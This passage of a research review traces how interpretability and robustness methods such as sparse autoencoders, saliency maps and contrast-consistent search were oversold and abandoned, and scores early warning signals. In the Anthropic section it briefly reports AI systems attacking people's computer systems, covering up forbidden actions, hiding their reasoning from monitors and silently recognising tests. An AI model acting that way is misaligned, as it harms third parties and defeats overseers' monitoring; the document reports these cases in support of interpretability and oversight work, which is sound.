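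The review measured what papers reported, so a benchmark without a stated justification may still be a good one. Two reviewers reading the same paper also agreed only moderately. But the figure for statistical tests depends little on judgement, and it suggests that Chanin would find unreliable comparisons well beyond SAEs. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for developers, which includes reporting uncertainty, testing for unrelated skills that might affect the score, and comparing results with those of similar benchmarks.

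*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes part of this check quantitative. Benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). SAEBench's metrics fail the first requirement on close variants, where their average correlation was 0.08. ETHICS does poorly on the second, because it correlates with general capability more strongly than two capability tests correlate with each other on average.

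Even metrics that agree may all miss the same fault. Shuffling the decoder in Chanin's SAE did not lower its scores on either version of probing or on automatic interpretability, because all three depend only on when latents are active. Anyone who tried to steer a model with the shuffled SAE would have discovered the fault immediately.

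## How negative results spread and change what researchers do

Chanin's audit recommended dropping two of SAEBench's metrics, but some researchers were still reporting both six months later. People act on a negative result only if they hear about it, believe it and have some reason to change what they do. A leading laboratory publicly cut its SAE research about a year and a half after the first influential papers, but it is hard to identify when anyone stopped using saliency maps.

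### How long each retreat took

Each interval below is the time between two publication dates. Which paper was the first influential one and which test was decisive are judgements made in hindsight, and other people might reasonably disagree. A warning here means a published negative result, so caveats that developers included in their own papers don't count.

| Case | First influential paper | First warning | Decisive test | Change of course |
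|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2017 (4 years) | 2018 (5 years) | No clear date |
| Adversarial defences | 2015 | July 2016 (8 months) | 2018 (over 2 years) | Early 2020 (about 4 years) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Autumn 2023 | 2024 (about 1 year) | Early 2025 (about 1½ years) | March 2025 (about 1½ years) |

The last column covers two kinds of change. Developers of defences kept working on them, but by early 2020 nearly all were testing against adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind instead moved researchers to other work.

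SAEs seem to have reached a decisive test much faster than saliency maps did, but the difference depends on when the count starts. If it starts in 2016 for saliency maps, when Grad-CAM's developers began to promise help with bias and trust, their decisive test came after two years instead of five.

The time between the decisive test and the change of course may be more informative. For SAEs it was close to zero, because the DeepMind team ran its test to decide whether to continue and published the result and the decision together. The sanity checks reached thousands of scattered users of saliency maps, none of whom had agreed to act on the results.

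### Why DeepMind cut back on SAEs

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They planned to compare related models, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They would keep SAEs as one of their tools.

The team called its own result on harmful requests disheartening but not enough to justify the change, because it was not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs. The team was more worried by the pattern of failures in probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes that included a clear baseline mostly involved artificial tasks, such as recognising regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing task on which they outperform other methods.

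Suppose a researcher gives even odds that SAEs are a big step forward, and thinks a failure on any one task is twice as likely if they aren't. One failure lowers the probability of a big step forward from 1/2 to 1/3. Four independent failures lower it to 1/(1 + 2⁴) = 1/17, or about 6%. The four real studies overlapped too much to be independent, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures but stronger evidence than one.

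Smith and colleagues also argued that the field's large effort on SAEs made most sense if SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they speculated that the field had over-invested, though they still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

The team was less sure about the future of SAEs, because it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training objective, had already made substantial progress on feature absorption. The team wanted more work on fixing known faults and making training cheaper, and less competition over sparsity and reconstruction. It said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main problems with them.

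### From one method to a whole research programme

The doubts soon extended to the larger goal SAEs were meant to serve, a complete account of how a network works. In July 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda and summarised him as believing that the most ambitious version of this goal is "probably dead". Nanda had once seen a small chance that such research would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium-sized one. The field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, and Nanda thought it was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

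On 1 December 2025 the team described a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They said that over the past year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, using measurable tasks to check their progress. One reason was that AI models had improved enough for researchers to study, for example, how a model behaves when it recognises a test, which was hardly possible with earlier models. Another was that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful.

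They also thought they had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity, and doubted that they could have reached any confident conclusion about SAEs without trying them on practical tasks. In a talk at about the same time, Nanda admitted he had learned little in the first half of 2024. If they had spent those months testing SAEs on practical tasks, the retreat might have come half a year sooner, though the SAEs would have been less mature.

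Some researchers disagreed with the new direction. One objected in the discussion of the post that the most important discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team had already conceded in the post that this might be true, and was divided over how much weight to give it. But they thought curiosity-driven work was over-represented, because many researchers enjoy it most.

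Another commenter, who had doubted this kind of interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for the post, saying that most people change direction quietly. If that is right, the public record is a biased sample of the cases where researchers abandoned a method. Other teams may have dropped SAEs or saliency maps without announcing it.

### Anthropic's change of focus

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

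Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. It was now focusing on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

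Several of the reasons reflect new needs. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find out what the models were thinking at the time. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey gave the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cited an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

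Lindsey acknowledged that the original programme's goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, had proved difficult, but said that translating activations into text was proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

DeepMind made its decision after SAEs lost a series of comparisons. Anthropic might have made much the same change even if SAEs had won them, because its models had started to cause incidents that someone had to investigate. It should therefore not be counted as a second laboratory that gave up on SAEs because they failed a test. Anyone who uses a cut in effort as evidence that a method was oversold has to rule out the possibility that the laboratory had new problems to work on.

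### What happened to SAEs afterwards

The DeepMind team had written that SAEs were not useless, but that qualification often got lost. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by an interpretability researcher who writes as agarriga, describes meeting people who say that SAEs don't work and imply that one should work on something else. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had distorted findings in the other direction by turning cautious papers about interpretability into a claim that the problem was solved.

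agarriga considers the new attitude an overcorrection, despite never having got any help from SAEs in research of their own. Many latents are interpretable, and researchers can allow for the rest by adding an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to copy. If they trace a computation through the latents and the error term turns out to matter, they know that the SAE has missed something relevant. Anthropic used this technique to study many computations inside its models. The rest of agarriga's case rests on improvements that nobody had made yet, such as using earlier words in the text to decide which latents should be active. This is a reason for some people to keep working on SAEs, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed.

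Work on SAEs continued. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme still called them "a valuable tool" when they published a version that averages activations over a turn of conversation.

A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had kept an autoencoder's basic design but replaced the list of latents with ordinary prose. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had also led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

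Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method outperformed the baselines. But the training still rewards accurate reconstruction, the proxy metric that had misled SAE designers, and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers therefore measured the descriptions' informativeness, which rose during training for all three models they tried, and checked their case studies with independent methods.

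In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* raised a more basic challenge to SAEs. In it, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, the hypothesis behind SAEs. One famous piece of evidence was a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who once found such evidence convincing, now blames faults in that classifier's architecture and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% are interpretable in a classifier of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

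Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it also holds for language models, SAEs were built to solve a problem that these models mostly don't have, but interpretability as a whole has better prospects than DeepMind or Anthropic had come to expect.

### Why saliency maps stayed in use

Saliency maps have no obvious counterpart to DeepMind's post. Rajpurkar's team was still testing seven saliency methods on chest X-rays four years after the sanity checks, and the radiologists in the lung-scan experiment worked with Grad-CAM.

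Saliency methods stayed in use partly because the sanity checks gave mixed results. Grad-CAM had largely passed them, so a doctor or engineer who kept using it was not ignoring a clear refutation.

Cost probably mattered as well. Saliency maps cost almost nothing to compute, so no manager has to decide whether to keep funding them. Training SAEs on a large model is expensive, and a laboratory that employs a team to do it will eventually ask whether the results justify the expense. Influence over SAE research was also concentrated. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring, and dates the turning point to the post from Nanda's own team. No single group could have had the same effect on saliency map research by changing its mind.

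Brain imaging also changed slowly after the dead salmon study embarrassed the field in 2009. That study made people aware of one error, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces others that took more than a decade of separate studies to document. In 2016, researchers reported that widely used statistical procedures inflated the rate of false positives. In 2020, others found that research groups reached different results from the same data and the same question. Papers on the effects of small samples were still appearing in 2022.

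### How long refuted claims last in other sciences

In medicine and psychology, researchers have measured what happens to a claim after someone contradicts it. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined what citing articles wrote about a claim, because a simple citation count includes papers that cite the claim to attack it. It followed two influential observational studies from 1993, which had suggested that vitamin E greatly reduces heart disease. Large randomised trials later contradicted this.

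The claim still had defenders after the trials. Some pointed to possible biases, and others to real differences between the studies' patients, treatments and outcomes. For beta-carotene, another supplement, articles kept citing the original claim favourably long after contrary evidence appeared, without addressing that evidence.

A refuted claim can last because its defenders dispute the refutation, or because other papers repeat the claim without mentioning the refutation. Arad and colleagues resembled the defenders of vitamin E when they replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents, and they turned out to be partly right. Papers that report SCR and TPP without mentioning the audit look more like the beta-carotene articles, although some researchers may have finished their experiments before the audit came out. More evidence can settle a dispute between informed people, but it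 can't correct the beliefs of readers who never see it.

In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers that other researchers could replicate and papers that they couldn't. The papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than the others, according to Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*.

Failed replications still appear to have some effect. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. It estimated that publishing the failure was associated with an average fall of 14% in citations to the original paper over a 14-year period, and that the effect grew with time.

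The two findings are compatible. Suppose a paper that doesn't replicate would receive 50 citations a year and a sound one receives 34. If refutation cuts the first paper's citations by 14%, it still receives 43, well ahead of the second. The samples differ, so these numbers only illustrate the relative sizes of the two effects, but they suggest that scientists cite a paper less after it is refuted, though not by enough. Compared with that, DeepMind's response to its own results was unusually strong.

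### Who notices, and what it costs them

Many of the people who noticed that a method was oversold were close to it, including a co-author of SmoothGrad, a developer of SAEBench and several builders of Gemma Scope. They know where a method is weak, and others tend to believe them because these insiders had hoped for a different answer. They also decide when to look for those weaknesses. The sceptic who thanked Nanda had criticised the approach for years, apparently without much effect on its popularity.

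Specialist attackers produced most of the negative results on adversarial defences. They had a better incentive than researchers testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a successful attack is a clear, publishable result that anyone can check by running the code. Someone who finds that SAEs do slightly worse than a linear probe has a less clear result, and must first persuade readers that the comparison was fair.

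*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes what deters critics. One researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because nobody had tuned the standard one properly. The researcher documented this only on Twitter because they thought the field would not value a paper about it. In another case, a respected but less prominent journal published a critical reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples. The reply has 2% as many citations as the original.

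Conferences also have trouble catching errors before they accept a paper. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade, and reviewers have only a few weeks to assess them. The largest conferences generally have no procedure for correcting a paper after accepting it, and they cannot force anyone to withdraw one.

Other fields have similar problems. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which only 1% of published studies were replications. In a survey of reviewers for social science journals, 54% preferred studies with new findings.

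Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main machine-learning conferences create a separate track for refutations, with the same standing as ordinary papers. Researchers could criticise their own earlier work or other people's, and anyone whose paper was criticised would take part in the review to keep it fair. The track would probably begin as a pilot. As an example, they included a critique of a paper that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation in 2025.

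They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be technically correct while the story around it is misleading. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of researchers who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also gave directions for travelling to Rome by train, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong new association that drowned out the old one. Rerunning the original experiment would not have revealed this.

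The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and several of their examples are disputes that some of them took part in. The history of the three methods gives the proposal only partial support. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared at NIPS, so a major critique of saliency maps reached the field without a separate track. DeepMind published its negative result on SAEs as an informal post because the team did not think the material suited a paper. The post became influential anyway, probably because of who had written it. An unknown student with the same data would have benefited much more from a formal track.

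### Does the hype cycle fit?

agarriga tells the history of SAEs as a hype cycle, a model popularised by the consulting firm Gartner. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise to an inflated peak and collapse into disillusionment. They then recover gradually, as people learn what the technology is good for, and settle at a productive level.

SAEs fit the first half of the model well, since excitement about them peaked in 2024 and collapsed in 2025. Their fit with the second half is less clear, because the continuing work could be the start of a recovery or the remains of a larger effort. If natural language autoencoders succeed, people could count them as a recovery of SAEs or as their replacement, and the model doesn't specify which.

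The other cases fit poorly with a pattern of peak, collapse and recovery. Enthusiasm for saliency maps peaked, but their use did not visibly collapse. Defensive distillation collapsed and has not recovered in the ten years since. Adversarial training never collapsed, because later attacks barely changed the modest robustness figure its developers had reported.

In 2016 Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records of technologies and found inconsistencies. The hype cycle model is especially unhelpful for deciding whether to keep funding a method after a bad year, because it always predicts a recovery. In mid-2016, for example, it would have predicted one for defensive distillation.

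## Which early signals went with a later retreat

Managers and funders choose methods before they know how they will turn out. Past cases can help them only if early signals went with later retreats. Warning signs are easy to find in a method known to have failed, so it is useful to check whether methods that held up showed the same signs.

### Six candidate signals

Six weaknesses in early evaluations recur in the cases so far. Someone who didn't know the outcome could have recorded each of them from published papers:

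- The method has no simple baseline. The coder reads the results in the founding paper (the first influential one) and looks for figures from a cheaper or older method on the advertised job.
- Nobody ran a randomised control. The coder looks for a run on an untrained network, or with random choices in place of the method's own. For defences the question doesn't arise.
- The main evidence is hand-picked examples. The coder checks whether the central claim rests on scores for a whole test set or random sample, or on cases the researchers selected.
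- Only the inventors have tested the method. The coder lists the author teams of every test in the first two years, stopping at the first published negative result.
- The headline score is a proxy metric with no shown link to the job. For a defence, this includes accuracy under an attack that nobody adapted to it.
- The premise rests on very few examples. The coder writes down the factual assumption the method needs and counts the independent cases that support it.

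### Three less famous cases

Attention weights became popular as explanations because the model already computes them. Many language models give each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and use the weights to average the information from all the words. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over a sentence, as if they showed why the model produced its output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that changed the model's output by no more than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one text at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that a trained model could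 have used those weights throughout.

They also ran a simple baseline that gave every word the same weight. On film reviews, this lowered the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) only from 0.831 to 0.822, but on hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Because attention hardly matters on the reviews, finding other weights that work there is weak evidence about whether attention can explain a model that relies on it. The exchange weakened the general claim but did not settle it.

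Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had a more ambitious goal, to find out what a language model takes to be true without relying on what it says. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The probe never sees the correct answers. Training minimises

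(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten collections of questions, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger compared CCS with random probes, a control that had been missing. CCS was more accurate, but not by a huge margin, since random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easiest datasets. For most datasets, Roger also found more than 20 orthogonal probes that were about as accurate as the CCS probe.

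Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed why the training goal doesn't single out truth. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and CCS often learned to detect the word instead of the reviewer's opinion. A probe that gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every review ending in "banana", and the reverse for "shed", makes both terms of the loss zero, just as a perfect probe for truth would. The researchers proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the question can also reach zero loss.

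Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximated how the error on a test case x changes when a training example z gets slightly more weight:

influence of z on x = −∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's weights, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a small image network, the correlation between estimated and real changes was 0.86.

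Influence functions looked refuted for a few years, then came back into use with a narrower claim about what they predict. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported that their estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) then argued that much of the error came from comparing the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch, when influence functions predict how an already trained network would shift in response to a change in the data. In 2023 Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an improved version to language models with up to 52 billion weights, but could check its accuracy only on much smaller networks.

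### Coding eleven methods

A fair sample also includes methods that succeeded. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing survived years of attacks. Linear probes, which Alain and Bengio proposed in 2016 for studying a network's layers, held up as detectors. The fourth success is deep ensembles, from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their predictions. Disagreement between the copies indicates that the answer is uncertain. In a large 2019 comparison, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan, found that ensembles did best on most measures when the test data differed from the training data.

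The coding below is this report's own. "Yes" means that the signal was present, and a dash means that it doesn't apply.

| Method | No simple baseline | No randomised control | Hand-picked examples | Tested only by inventors | Proxy metric | Few examples for premise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency maps (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Retreat |
| Defensive distillation (2015) | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes | No | Retreat |
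| Thermometer encoding (2018) | No | – | No | Yes | No | No | Retreat |
| CCS (2022) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Retreat |
| SAEs (2023) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Retreat |
| Attention as explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Influence functions (2017) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Adversarial training (2017) | No | – | No | No | No | Yes | Held up |
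| Linear probes (2016) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Held up |
| Deep ensembles (2016) | No | – | No | No | No | No | Held up |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | No | – | No | No | No | No | Held up |

Several entries could reasonably have been marked differently. The 2023 papers on SAEs compared latents with neurons and with older ways of splitting up activations, but not with a probe on a practical safety task, so SAEs get a "yes" for the missing baseline. No single paper proposed attention as an explanation, so the attention row describes common practice.

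Deciding what counted as a retreat also took judgement. Google DeepMind's announcement about SAEs is a clear retreat. One of SmoothGrad's co-authors helped run the sanity checks, which is a milder case. Thermometer encoding and CCS count as retreats mainly because critics refuted their central claims.

Thermometer encoding is hard to fit into a short checklist of early signals. Its developers compared it with adversarial training, tested it on whole image collections and designed an attack for it, but it still failed. The visible warning was that an attacker with less information did better than one with more, a sign that applies only to defences.

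### What one signal is worth

Three of the five methods that retreated lacked a simple baseline, or 60%. That figure means little until one knows how often successful methods lacked one too. The right measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(signal | retreat) / P(signal | held up)

In the table, 3 of the 5 methods that researchers later retreated from lacked a baseline, as did 1 of the 4 that held up. The ratio of these shares is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. To update the odds of a retreat, one multiplies them by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. Someone who started at even odds would move to 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%. If the method does have a baseline, the ratio is (2/5)/(3/4) = 0.53, and the same person would move to a probability of 35%.

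Three of the four methods without a baseline in the table retreated, but that 75% depends on how many failures someone chose to include. With 50 failures and four successes at the same rates, 30 failures and one success would lack a baseline, so the figure would rise to 97% while the likelihood ratio stayed at 2.4.

| Signal | Among retreats | Among methods that held up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
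| No simple baseline | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2.4 |
| No randomised control | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | Undefined |
| Hand-picked examples | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | Undefined |
| Tested only by inventors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | Undefined |
| Proxy metric | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3.2 |
| Few examples for premise | 0 or 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 or 0.8 |

A ratio is undefined when no successful method in the sample had the signal, because the calculation then divides by zero. This doesn't mean that the signal is infinitely informative.

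### Why these ratios are weak evidence

With nine methods, changing one entry can nearly erase a result. If a coder decided that SAEs had a simple baseline, the ratio of 2.4 would fall to 1.6. If instead one more successful method turned out to lack a baseline, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Both changes together would bring it to 0.8. Chance is also a good explanation. If the four "yes" entries were assigned at random among the nine methods, there would be a 36% chance of at least three falling on methods that later saw a retreat.

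Hindsight affects both the entries and the choice of signals. Anyone coding these methods already knows what happened to them, and the definition of a method's "advertised job" is loose enough to let them judge the failures more harshly. The six signals also came from studying famous failures, several of which are in the table. A real test would need methods that weren't used to choose the signals, coded by people who didn't know the outcomes.

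The link between testing only by the inventors and a later retreat looks like the strongest pattern, partly because of how the tests were counted. The count stops at the first negative result, which came after eight months for distillation and three for CCS, whereas outsiders had two years to test the methods that held up. If the count stopped after three months for every method, most of the successful ones would probably also be recorded as tested only by their inventors.

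Weak baselines are also too common to be very informative. McGreivy and Hakim put their frequency at 79% in research on fluid flow. Suppose that 79% of all methods have a weak baseline, that researchers eventually retreat from half of all methods, and that every method they retreat from had a weak baseline. Then 58% of the successes must have had one too, because the average of 100% and 58% is 79%. Weak baselines would be 1.7 times as common among the retreats as among the successes (1/0.58), which is the highest ratio these assumptions allow. In such a field, a good baseline is more informative than a weak one because it is rarer.

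The ratios also can't be multiplied together, because the signals overlap. Of the four methods that had a proxy metric and later saw a retreat, three also lacked a simple baseline, as did the one successful method with a proxy metric. Researchers who never try a method on its intended task will usually produce both signals, so counting them separately counts much of the same evidence twice.

### The dispute over single neurons

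The table's entry on the premise behind SAEs is still open. The premise is that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. Anthropic (2023) gave this reason when it introduced its SAEs, citing a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. If the premise was poorly supported, people could have noticed before laboratories spent years on SAEs.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons for later neurons to reassemble. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that no later neuron reads the combination. The two published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

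The essay's evidence on language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their loosest measure.

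Better tools and newer models explain some of this difference, but so does the definition of "one job". One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts such offshoots as related, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

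A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is compatible with much of the older evidence. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single effect on the output, even though it responds to two unrelated subjects. The older view, that it mixes subjects, holds for an auditor who wants to use it to detect Bible passages, because it will also respond to password software.

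Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggested another way for both sides to be partly right. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. Linsefors expects the model to squeeze many concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, where the overlapping signals would create too much noise. If so, the findings on neurons would undermine SAEs trained on neuron activations, such as Anthropic's in 2023, but not the larger ones Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream in 2024.

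### Could people have seen the weak premise earlier?

The premise contains two claims with different amounts of support. One is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. The other is that networks learn to spread concepts over unrelated neurons and later put them back together. The main direct example of the second claim in a real network was a single circuit. Anyone could have counted the published circuits in 2020, more than three years before the first influential SAE papers.

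*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used simple probes to search language models and reported clear examples of both single-concept neurons and superposition. A careful coder in autumn 2023 could therefore have answered "yes" for one claim and "no" for the other, which is why the table entry is "disputed".

Checking how well a method's premise was supported would not have helped much to predict a retreat. Adversarial training held up, although its premise was as thinly supported as that of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It assumed that attacks started from different points end at nearly the same error, and the detailed evidence published for this covered only a handful of images. DeepMind's retreat from SAEs also had little to do with whether individual neurons mix several concepts, as the method assumes, since SAEs could lose to simpler methods either way.

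### Does the new claim show the same signals?

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

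Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as someone can know what most of the words in a language mean and still be unable to follow an argument written in it. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken the essay too far.

Outsiders tested the work unusually fast. The Anthropic fellows and an independent group both published experiments within about six weeks of the essay. The independent group's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). That paper had shown that one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, predicts almost as well without most of its neurons on any given token. Many of the model's neurons are grouped into "experts", and it uses only a few experts at a time. When Tigges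 and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai pointed out that these figures all came from one model, and that they left out an expert that is always on. Counting it raises the share to about 18%. The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It rose in the other three families of conventional models too, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

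An auditor who wants to explain one token of output from a large model has to read far more neurons than the percentages imply, and the number seems to grow with model size. This makes the finding less useful, though each of the 286,000 neurons might still have a single clear function.

The other signals apply only partly to the new claim. The essay relies largely on memorable examples, such as a neuron for the Titanic, but Goodfire also published an atlas of neurons where readers can choose their own examples. Tigges and colleagues include a comparison with random directions. An untrained network would be a tougher control, because Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE latents could score about as well in an untrained network as in a trained one.

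The proxy metric is a bigger worry. An AI judge given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron described as "Colorado", it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Telling it from a passage about Utah would better test whether the description is precise. A stricter test in the same paper replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

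*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides a first comparison of neurons with simple alternatives on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions and their effects on the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

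For a known concept with labelled examples, single neurons seem to perform worse than a trained classifier, much as SAEs performed worse than linear probes. Single neurons have a practical advantage over SAEs because they don't require training a second network. All of these results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' own models, but expected at least some of them to carry over.

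None of the six signals covers money, which may matter in this case. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks make tests by people outside Goodfire more valuable, though they are not evidence that the claim is false. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure next with its own labelling study.

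## How well people have forecast what a safety method will deliver

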